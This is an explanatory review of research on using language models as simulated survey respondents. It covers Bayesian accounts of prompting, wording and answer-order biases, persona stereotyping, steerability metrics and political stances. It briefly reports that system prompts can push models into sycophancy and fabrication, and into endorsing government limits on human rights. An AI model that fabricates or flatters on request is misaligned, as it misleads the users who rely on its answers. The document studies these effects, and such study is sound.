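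A single group prompt may still reproduce the camps within a group. If the training text on an issue falls into two clusters, an instruction to answer as a U.S. voter might leave substantial weight on both. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor whose training includes sources that repeatedly draw new samples from the same mixture. A long prompt made of such samples can make the predictor reproduce the mixture. Survey tables and forum threads, where many members of a group answer in turn, might be such sources for a language model. Genewein and colleagues argue that the basic aspects of prompting they study hold at any scale, but their own exceptions show that the two-coin limit depends on the training data. Whether real models lose the camps therefore has to be measured. Researchers have compared the correlations in simulated and real polls, and the variety in simulated and real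 writing.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

The theory describes an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues warn that limited data, limited model capacity, imperfect training and unusual inputs can all make a large model fall short of this ideal, though they expect models to approach it as they improve. It is also hard to tell what would be substantially new to a large model, because its training mixture is known only implicitly. The mathematics assumes that training minimises prediction loss, but much of post-training rewards preferred answers instead, so the weight a chatbot gives to different sources need not match how common they were in the original text.

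Small networks trained for the task can come very close to the Bayesian optimum. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference (2025)*, a transformer trained on regression problems almost matched it after three or four examples. General-purpose language models are a harder test because they weren't trained on these particular problems.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had several small open models predict flips of a biased coin. When the prompt stated the bias in words, models without post-training largely ignored it and gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Post-trained versions did somewhat better, mostly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips helped a good deal, but even 100 didn't make the predictions fully match the coin's bias. The models' updates looked roughly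 Bayesian, except that older flips counted for less. These results are a poor sign for persona prompts, which usually describe a person without giving any of that person's answers, but newer models follow instructions much better than these did.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven open models with the same (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) rule over 100 flips. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. In a simulated poll, the first error would make respondents switch between sides, and the second would make them more one-sided than real people. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and all seven came from older families, so the errors may differ in size in current models.

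The Bayesian formula has predicted behaviour well with personas. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their version of it to part of their data, and its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. But they chose the starting odds and the rate at which evidence accumulates to match each model's behaviour, so the result shows that a Bayesian curve describes the change well, but not that the models weigh evidence correctly.

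Bayesian behaviour can be tested without knowing the training mixture. When a Bayesian predictor conditions on answers it has generated, its average prediction shouldn't change. With the two coins, generating a head raises the predicted chance of heads on the next flip to 0.68 and generating a tail lowers it to 0.32, so the average is still 0.50. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property in three experiments and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

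Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Drift to Coherence* that those tasks were artificial. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, since a stable average is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but doesn't prove it. A questionnaire may also end before the probabilities settle. If similar drift occurs across different questions, even the single-question percentages in a simulated poll could be wrong.

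The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 letters from random processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a process tracks the probability of each hidden state. The researchers could read these probabilities from the models' internal values with a linear formula, whose best fit for each model and process had an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Replacing that part of the internal values with an unrelated state made the predictions much worse, so the models were using the information. However, the researchers had picked 40 processes that the models could predict well, and the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to level off, which is far more text than a one-line persona provides.

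*Everything Everywhere All at Once (2024)* reports that language models can carry out several tasks at once when the prompt contains examples of each, and that larger models match the proportions of the tasks more closely. A single prompt can therefore make a model draw on several sources, at least when it shows examples of all of them. This would be enough to reproduce the split between the two camps on one question. To keep a simulated person in one camp for ten questions, the model must also stick with the camp its first answers came from.

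Models that reason before they answer may be able to work out the correct probabilities explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update probabilities in context, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. Such a model could presumably calculate the 0.68 for a divided group if it were told the size of each camp and how its members tend to answer.

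## Experiments that reword the prompt and keep the question

Pollsters who want the same information from a model rarely write the same prompt. They might write "What is your opinion on the following proposition?" or "State your opinion on the following proposition", and list the answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or in reverse. These choices wouldn't matter if the model's answers depended only on the question and the requested persona. To test whether they do, researchers hold the question and persona fixed, vary something that should make no difference, and measure how much the answers change.

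*QSTN* (2025) presents a software tool that gives questionnaires to language models and can make the usual changes to the prompt. The tool can reverse or shuffle the answer options, relabel them from A/B/C to 1/2/3, swap words for synonyms, or paraphrase the whole question. Other experiments switch to another language or drop the answer options, and it is debatable whether the question then stays the same. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the official translations of a political questionnaire but warns that they may not be equivalent as measuring instruments. It doesn't try to separate the effect of the language from that of the translation.

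### Forced choices and free answers

Many early tests of political stance used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers.

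Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. The most compliant model gave a valid answer about three-quarters of the time, and four of the ten gave none. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. In 63 it argued both sides, and in only 6 it refused to answer. Adding to the prompt that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose made GPT-3.5 choose almost every time. It had little effect on GPT-4, and the Llama 2 models complied less than they had with a plain instruction to choose. Most of the earlier studies had therefore measured which side a model takes when forced to choose, although models often took neither side when they were not forced.

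They then tried ten wordings of the introductory question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied most. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions depending on the wording, and Mistral did so on 14.

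The researchers make the shift sound bigger than it is by pointing out that these gaps are larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass in 2020. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the website's scoring and found that only 18 propositions affect the economic score. Changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, so two such changes would more than account for GPT-3.5's economic shift. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

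In the last experiment, the prompts asked for free text with a clear stance, such as a blog post or a contribution to a podcast. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither moved from disagreement to agreement on any. This one-way shift suggests that the format was partly responsible, either because multiple choice favours "agree" or because an opinion piece favours an objection. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved the models to the right, but that may only reflect which left-wing statements they had previously agreed with. Even in free text, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across wordings on 13 propositions.

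Later studies disagree about how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options and another in which models answered fairly consistently in both formats. *Templated or fully synthetic?* warns that a model may recognise a closed question as a test and respond differently than it would to an ordinary user, so it uses requests that imitate real chat logs.

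Adding one answer option can change the conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o again ranked the countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair, so all the countries came out equal.

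Khan and colleagues conclude that the format had largely created the preference. But format and post-training could equally have produced the neutral answer, as a safe reply that a model gives whenever one is available. A lean that appears only in forced choices would matter if a company used a model to choose between two job applicants, because the model would have to pick one. The appropriate format therefore depends on how people will use the model. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting in which they were tested.

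### Answer order and labels

Multiple-choice answers carry another distortion, which has nothing to do with their content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The survey asks about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. For each question, they recorded the probabilities of the labels A, B and so on, and repeated this with the answers in different orders. If a model responds only to the content of k answers, each answer spends an equal share of the time next to the letter A, so the average probability of "A" is 1/k. They define the excess as A-bias:

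A-bias = average P("A") − 1/k

All the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled "A", and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. With GPT-2, swapping the order of "male" and "female" could change a simulated population from mostly one sex to mostly the other.

Averaging over the orders of the answer options cancels the preference for a letter. After this averaging, models without post-training gave every answer about the same probability, both on sex, where Americans split evenly, and on having given birth in the past year, where nearly all of them answer "no". Post-trained models varied more from question to question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

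This creates a problem for studies that look for the group a model most resembles. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 90 to 10, a model that picks at random will look more like the first group, though it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys as well. Earlier research had reported that models without post-training were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and these groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories.

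A language model has no sex or income, so an even spread of answers to the census questions may be reasonable when the prompt gives no persona. The opinion surveys are better evidence, although the models are now old. Khan and colleagues tested five newer ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, and separately asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore change whether a model seems culturally closer to Japan or to Brazil.

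### More wordings and newer models

Debevc and colleagues ran a much larger version of the paraphrase test on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, framing, answer format, answer order and persona wording, in 14 languages. Röttger and colleagues had recorded greedy answers, which a tiny push can reverse. This test instead used the expected score, calculated from the model's probabilities for all four answers. The variation in a score then splits into two parts:

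Var(score) = E[Var(score | prompt)] + Var(E[score | prompt])

Scores vary both because sampling is random under a fixed prompt and because the prompt itself changes. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. Most models' average scores over the 300 combinations were still left-leaning and libertarian.

The smallest models scored near the centre, which does not necessarily mean they were moderate. The design rotates the answer options, so a model that picks at random or always picks the first option averages exactly zero on each scale. A model that always answers "agree" can score well away from the centre because the propositions are not politically balanced.

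Some changes of wording carry a political signal. *Framing the Narrative* compares pairs of questions that differ only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, with each version shifting answers toward the side whose terms it used. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The paper acknowledges that such terms are not strictly equivalent, so a model that responds to them may be responding to a difference in meaning. The result still matters for simulated polls, because pollsters on opposite sides who each used their own side's terms would tend to get answers closer to their own views.

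Models also differ considerably in how stable their stances are. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* took the majority answer over several paraphrases, which removes some of the noise, and then changed the language or put an argument before the question. Mistral's stance changed on 19 of 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini was the most stable. Adding an argument goes beyond rewording, so 19 is too high an estimate of the effect of wording alone.

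Other researchers emphasise what stays the same. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on several different political tests. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on value-laden survey questions and reports that changing the prompt altered the size of the models' bias but never its direction. These findings are compatible with the evidence of instability, because a model's overall lean often survives a rewording even when its exact score and many of its single answers change. A stance score therefore describes a model and a prompt together, and even an average over 300 prompts depends on which 300 the researchers chose. Checking whether any of these scores is accurate requires data from real people.

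### Nine ways to ask for the same persona

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the method to persona prompts. They identified, from 47 earlier papers, three ways of assigning a role and three ways of conveying who the person is, which combine into nine types of prompt. They used these prompts to request 15 personas, with a woman, a man and a nonbinary person from each of five groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White). They tested five open models: Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7 and 32 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion).

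Two of the tasks asked for free text, either a self-description or a social media bio. Lutz and colleagues started from the view that real people's self-descriptions can hardly be told apart by race and gender alone, so large differences between the simulated groups suggest stereotyping. They counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for the White or male personas, and measured how much the texts within each group differed in meaning.

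Nonbinary personas did worst, with the most marked words and the least variety, and male personas did best. Among the ethnic groups, the Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas did worst. Typical marked words were "resilience" for Black women, "faith" for Middle Eastern men, and "identity" for nonbinary people of every ethnicity. Flattening means showing a group as more uniform than it is.

The form of the prompt made a large difference. Prompts that used a surname, or that presented the persona's details as an interview, produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also increased the variety of the texts, except in Gemma and the larger Llama. The difference was clearest in the language of the answers, as models playing a Hispanic person sometimes answered English prompts in Spanish. OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when given prompts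 of the type "Think of a Hispanic woman", but none when the same description came in interview format or with a surname.

Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they convey less about identity. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people in France, such as a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. A persona like this avoids American stereotypes because it doesn't portray the Black American the researchers wanted.

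In the third task, the models answered 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Lutz and colleagues compared the answers with those of the real groups. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move along the answer scale. A lower distance means a closer match, and random answers scored 0.25. The table gives the average distances for OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model.

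| How the prompt conveys the group | "You are ..." | "Think of ..." | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname ("Ms. Garcia") | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Description ("a Hispanic woman") | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Category labels ("a person of gender 'female'") | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The interview format helped a little when the prompt named the group openly. Surnames brought no improvement for this model, so the evidence for using them comes from the free-text tasks. The ranking of the groups also changed, with White personas now furthest from the people they represented (0.15 for women and 0.16 for men) and Black personas closest (0.12). The Pew data had no figures for nonbinary or Middle Eastern people, so this comparison leaves out two of the groups with the most stereotyped texts.

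The larger Llama and Gemma did worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, the larger Llama gave a single option a probability above 0.999, but real groups are almost never so united. Suppose a group divides 60 to 40 on a yes/no question. A model that always answers "yes" has a distance of 0.40, while one that flips a coin has a distance of 0.10, even though the first model has the majority right. The larger Llama was good at finding the majority answer, so it would be of some use for predicting which side wins in a group, but not by how much.

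The choice of model mattered far more for survey answers than the type of prompt. Lutz and colleagues didn't randomise the order of the options, so some of the distances may reflect a preference for certain option letters.

### Whether people shift in the same way

People's answers depend on wording too, and survey researchers have studied this for decades. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are asked about (acquiescence bias), and on written lists they favour the options near the top. If models shifted in the same direction and by the same amount, their sensitivity would make them better substitutes for human respondents. Röttger and colleagues mention the human effects but call the instability of models "clearly much more extreme", though their experiments included no people. Survey experiments usually give each wording to a different random group and compare the averages,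 so they don't count how often one person contradicts themselves and can't be compared with GPT-3.5's 23 contradictions.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the direction of the shifts. The researchers made five kinds of change known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options, removing the middle one, or turning a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree ...?". They also made three kinds that people are known to cope with, all typos or scrambled letters. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times.

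None of the nine models shifted in the same direction as people on all five changes, and all of them shifted significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters. Llama 2 70B, without post-training, came closest to the human pattern. The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the versions without post-training to the changes that affect people, and more to the typos. People with firm opinions are less easily swayed by wording, but in seven of the nine models, the researchers found no link between how certain an answer was and how far it moved.

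*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) later tested acquiescence on a larger scale and found that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in every language tried. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Braun used 37,975 variations and found a bias towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. It adds that the direction depends on the model, with some strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". Braun's questions were about classifying legal texts, so the result may not carry over to opinions. A-bias also differs from the human pattern, because models favour the letter A even when that option isn't at the top of the list.

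There is much less evidence on whether these effects are as large in models as in people. Tjuatja and colleagues took the human effects from earlier research instead of surveying people themselves, and they say that they compare trends, not magnitudes. *Framing the Narrative* found that loaded terms shift models in the direction that research on people would predict, but it also had no human participants, so it could not show whether the shift is as large.

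Without that comparison, a pollster can't use what is known about people to correct a simulated poll. Some standard precautions still help. Shuffling the options removes much of the model's preference for a particular option letter, and reversing the meaning of half the questions largely cancels a bias towards "yes" or "no". Neither removes the effect of a synonym or a typo, so the pollster also has to try several wordings and report how much the results vary.

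## Experiments that ask the model for a given stance

In these experiments, researchers ask a model for a particular stance or personality, then measure how much its answers change and what else changes with them. In rewording experiments, by contrast, they look for changes that the prompt didn't ask for.

This takes at least two scores. The default score comes from prompts that request nothing, and the second comes from the same prompts with the request added. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, gives both for seven traits on a scale from 0 to 100:

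| Trait | No request | Request in the system prompt | Request before the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 67.9 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Humorous | 0.1 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| Making things up | 4.5 | 93.9 | 81.0 |
| Sycophantic | 4.3 | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Apathetic | 3.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Impolite | 0.0 | 51.7 | 42.0 |
| Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Average coherence of the text* | 98.2 | 91.8 | 91.5 |

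Requesting humour raised the humour score by 96 points, while requesting optimism raised the optimism score by only 30. But the model already scored 68 for optimism, so it could gain at most 32. The bottom row shows a small loss of coherence as a side effect.

The zeros for "evil" are more likely due to post-training against harmful requests than to an inability to write evil text. The paper's own method, applied without the prompt, raised the score to 24, although average coherence fell to 72.

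Defaults differ between models, which makes raw shifts hard to compare. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, therefore measured shifts against the whole range of possible behaviour. They listed statements in the system prompt as principles to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". Then they asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Their steerability index is

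index = (distance from the target before − distance after) / distance between the two extremes

If a model gives conscientious answers 60% of the time by default and 87% of the time with the principles added, the index is roughly 0.27. A model that starts at 90% can move at most about 0.10 in that direction but up to 0.90 in the other. Miehling and colleagues found that many models had skewed defaults and were easier to steer in one direction than in the other. The skew alone would produce some of that asymmetry.

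Log-odds, unlike percentages, have no upper limit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measure a persona's effect as the change in the log-odds of an answer when one attribute of the persona changes. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly a prompt influences the model, though percentages better reflect what a reader will notice.

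### Side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate two ways of missing a target. A model can move too little or too far in the requested direction, or it can change something else. They had models rewrite texts to alter their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Each text becomes a point with one coordinate per property, where z₀ is the original, z* the request and ẑ the result:

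steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

miscalibration = (part of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = (part of the error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

For example, a user wants to raise a text's formality from 0.4 to 0.8 and keep its length at 0.5. The model returns a text with formality and length both at 0.7. Formality rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, a shortfall of a quarter, so miscalibration is 0.25. Length changed by 0.2 and the text moved 0.36 in total, so the side-effect score is about 0.55.

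Llama-3.3-70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, so the unrequested change in a typical rewrite was about as large as the requested one. Telling the models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, so the models could produce cleaner rewrites than they usually returned.

A similar problem affects personas. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed one trait of a simulated person, such as willingness to take risks, and checked whether unrelated choices changed too. One question offered two phone cases that differed only in colour, vivid tangerine and muted pewter. When the prompt left such preferences open, changing the trait shifted unrelated choices in all 13 models tested. A model may have learned that risk-takers like bright colours, and nothing in the prompt ruled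 that out, so the shift isn't necessarily a mistake.

The researchers then added a sentence about colour to the prompt. They counted a choice as unstable if switching the risk trait changed its probability by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt gave the person a strong preference for one kind of colour, at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios were unstable in any of five open models. When it said the person had no preference, between 38% and 76% were unstable, depending on the model. A model could pass this test by picking the colours in the same proportions for the cautious person as for the risk-taker, even if it didn't pick each colour half the time.

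When asked directly, the models correctly reported that the simulated person had no colour preference, so checking only whether they had registered the instruction would have missed the problem. In a simulated investment study, colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points. Giving everyone a favourite colour would stop most of the drift, but it adds an opinion the person wasn't supposed to have and can also weaken the trait under study. In Qwen3-32B, stating a preference for one side of the unrelated choice reduced the effect of the main trait to 82% of its original size.

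Suppose a pollster asks a model to answer as an Ohio farmer, described once as religious and once as not, and its answers on rent control differ. The difference may come from religion, or from other traits that the model associates with religious people. Telling the model to hold those traits constant does not reliably remove their influence.

### Personas with unusual opinions

People often disagree with the groups they belong to. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, calculated from a Pew survey that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to its group makes its stance less likely, as with a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants.

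Their prompts stated the group and the stance, and asked for statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported, and its labels closely matched human raters' labels. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the requested stance, averaged over seven models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Random statements would score 50%.

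| Subject of the stance | No group named | Group more likely to hold it | Group less likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Steerability was on average 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones, and 16.6 points lower in politics. Compared with naming no group, naming a group that tends to hold the stance barely raised steerability, while naming one that tends to reject it lowered steerability by up to 16 points. In some of the failures, the model wrote the group's stereotyped opinion instead of the one in the prompt. For instance, when asked to write as the conservative who wants a path to citizenship, it wrote a statement about securing the borders.

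Liu and colleagues also compared three kinds of post-training. Models trained only to imitate good responses wrote 81.1% of statements on the requested side, compared with 87.8% for models trained directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The figure was 90.3% for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a separate network predicts people will prefer. The RLHF models gained more on stances typical of liberals and women than on those typical of conservatives and men. But they were also trained on different data from the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

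The most steerable models wrote the least varied statements. GPT-3.5 gave the requested political stance 100% of the time for congruous personas, but it scored 0.19 for diversity of meaning. Tulu 2 70B, which was trained only by imitation, scored 0.54. A pollster who used GPT-3.5 this way would have got simulated voters who all held the requested stance and gave much the same reasons for it, a flattening that steerability scores don't measure.

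Newer models still have trouble with some combinations of political views. Debevc and colleagues measured the default lean of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and also asked them to play five political roles, one for each quarter of the Political Compass and one for the centre. Larger models distinguished the roles more clearly. When asked to play the authoritarian left, however, most models failed to move towards the authoritarian end of the social scale. Most of the models are left-leaning and libertarian by default, so to play this role they must keep their economic lean and reverse their social one. The failure looks like the one Liu and colleagues found, although the models may just have a poor grasp of what "authoritarian left" means.

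The roles also had limited effects on practical tasks. When the same models had to detect hate speech, the assigned role made less difference than the model's size or the group the speech was about.

### Support for limits on human rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi et al., 2026) measures how far a system prompt can shift models' stances on human rights. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some restrictions are minor and others severe, and some take place during civil unrest or a natural disaster. Machine translations into seven other languages brought the total to 1,152 scenarios. Eleven models wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated every paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

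The default stance already varied a good deal. Models endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and more often after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. They also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones.

The researchers then added one of two system prompts, which told the model that it was a staunch defender of either "individual rights and personal freedoms" or "government authority and social control". They defined a model's steerability as the difference between its average ratings under the two prompts, which can be at most 4. The models' mean steerability was 3.10 in English, higher than in Romanian or Chinese, the other two languages they compared.

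This figure is the distance between two opposite roles, so it doesn't show how far either role moved a model from its default. Gemma 3 27B, the most steerable model, went from a default rating of 2.27 to close to 5 as the defender of government authority, a shift of about 2.7 points. The other role could lower the rating by at most 1.27, so most of the model's steerability was towards endorsing restrictions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least steerable, with a rating of only 2.4 as the defender of government authority. Unlike the average model, it was harder to steer in English than in the other two languages. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not fully carry over to those languages.

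GPT-4.1's ratings are approximate. On a sample of 100 paragraphs, two human raters gave the same score only 56% of the time, but were nearly always within one point of each other. Errors of that size could change the order of similar models, but they can't explain an average gap of three points.

Gemma 3 27B also had the second-lowest default rating of all the models, so a model that rejects restrictions by default isn't necessarily hard to steer towards supporting them. Across the eleven models, Samway and colleagues saw no correlation between default rating and steerability. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with free text, models were easier to steer towards the stance they had picked in the multiple-choice test only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

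*IssueBench*, by contrast, found that stronger default stances are harder to steer away from. Both findings could be true, because *IssueBench* compares issues and Samway and colleagues compare models. Within one model, a stronger default is harder to shift, but models may differ so much in their readiness to play a role that comparing them hides this effect. The measure used in the human-rights study also makes the effect hard to see, because two forceful prompts can push a model to opposite ends of the scale wherever it started. In addition, eleven models are too few to reveal a weak correlation.

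### Where default stances come from

Pretraining and post-training can both produce a default stance. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China's policies, while the other eight models mostly took the opposite side. Switching the language of the prompt was the most effective way to change a stance. The paper interprets this as a sign that some of the bias comes from pretraining text. That is plausible, because text in different languages often favors different sides of a dispute. DeepSeek's answers are harder to attribute to one phase, since a developer chooses both the pretraining text and the post-training.

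In RLHF, the network that predicts people's preferences, called a reward model, has a large influence on the result. From pairs of better and worse responses, it learns to give each response y a score r(y) so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂))

The difference r(y₁) − r(y₂) is therefore the log-odds that people will prefer the first response. The chatbot is then trained to write responses with high scores. If the reward model consistently scores one side of a political question higher, training pushes the chatbot towards that side.

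*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions seven open reward models favour, mostly with data from 2024. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 Pew survey questions. Elle converted the scores into probabilities with softmax and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the South and people with little formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with extreme political views and some religious groups ranked low.

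This result is surprising because chatbots tend to lean left and libertarian. Debevc and colleagues note that most researchers attribute that lean to the Western liberal values of the people who rate responses during post-training. Elle's reward models don't fit this explanation well.

However, the ranking may be partly an artefact. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, softmax turns them into a nearly even distribution. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such a distribution looks most like the answers of moderates and people on low incomes. A similar ranking could therefore arise without any preference for those groups.

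Elle also tried to change the reward models' scores by adding a group to the prompt, through a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member, or a survey question with its answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but very small (effect sizes of 0.064 to 0.148). Most reward models matched a group's opinions better without this addition. A reward model like this would favour roughly the same answer from a simulated farmer as from a simulated teacher, so training on its scores could make personas more alike.

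The finished chatbot still responds to personas. Zhou and colleagues compared seven pairs of small open models before and after post-training, using 57 attributes such as age, values and willingness to take risks. Depending on the pair, post-training multiplied the average effect of an attribute by 0.76 to 4.96. It also changed some effects more than others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of task.

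In a separate comparison with human surveys, the post-trained version always responded more strongly to personas, but it sometimes matched people's answers less well. Much of this loss came from overconfidence, which Zhou and colleagues could largely remove by adjusting the temperature. The adjustment didn't correct the order of the groups, so a model could still be wrong about which of two groups favoured something more.

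### Long conversations and opposing arguments

A chatbot also has to maintain its stance for a whole conversation, while the system prompt becomes a shrinking share of the context. The model's earlier replies can reinforce the requested stance or, after one lapse, weaken it.

Adding log-odds gives a rough estimate of how much a persistent user could weaken a system prompt's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a stance and each user message arguing against the stance subtracts 0.3. Five such messages would cancel the system prompt's effect. The real decline would probably slow down as messages accumulate, because Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in the context grows more slowly than the number of examples.

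Measurements of default stances suggest more stability than this calculation. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios of four stages each and rated their political lean from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Between the first stage and the last, the average change was only 0.61 points. The largest change was Grok's, at 8.44 points towards the conservative end. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in averages over 20 scenarios. Grok's scores also had a standard deviation of 31 points, nearly four times that of most other models, so its stance in any one scenario could be far from its overall average.

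*PoliticsBench* tracks the lean that a model already has when a conversation begins. A stance that the operator requests may be less durable, since it depends on text in the context and not on the weights.

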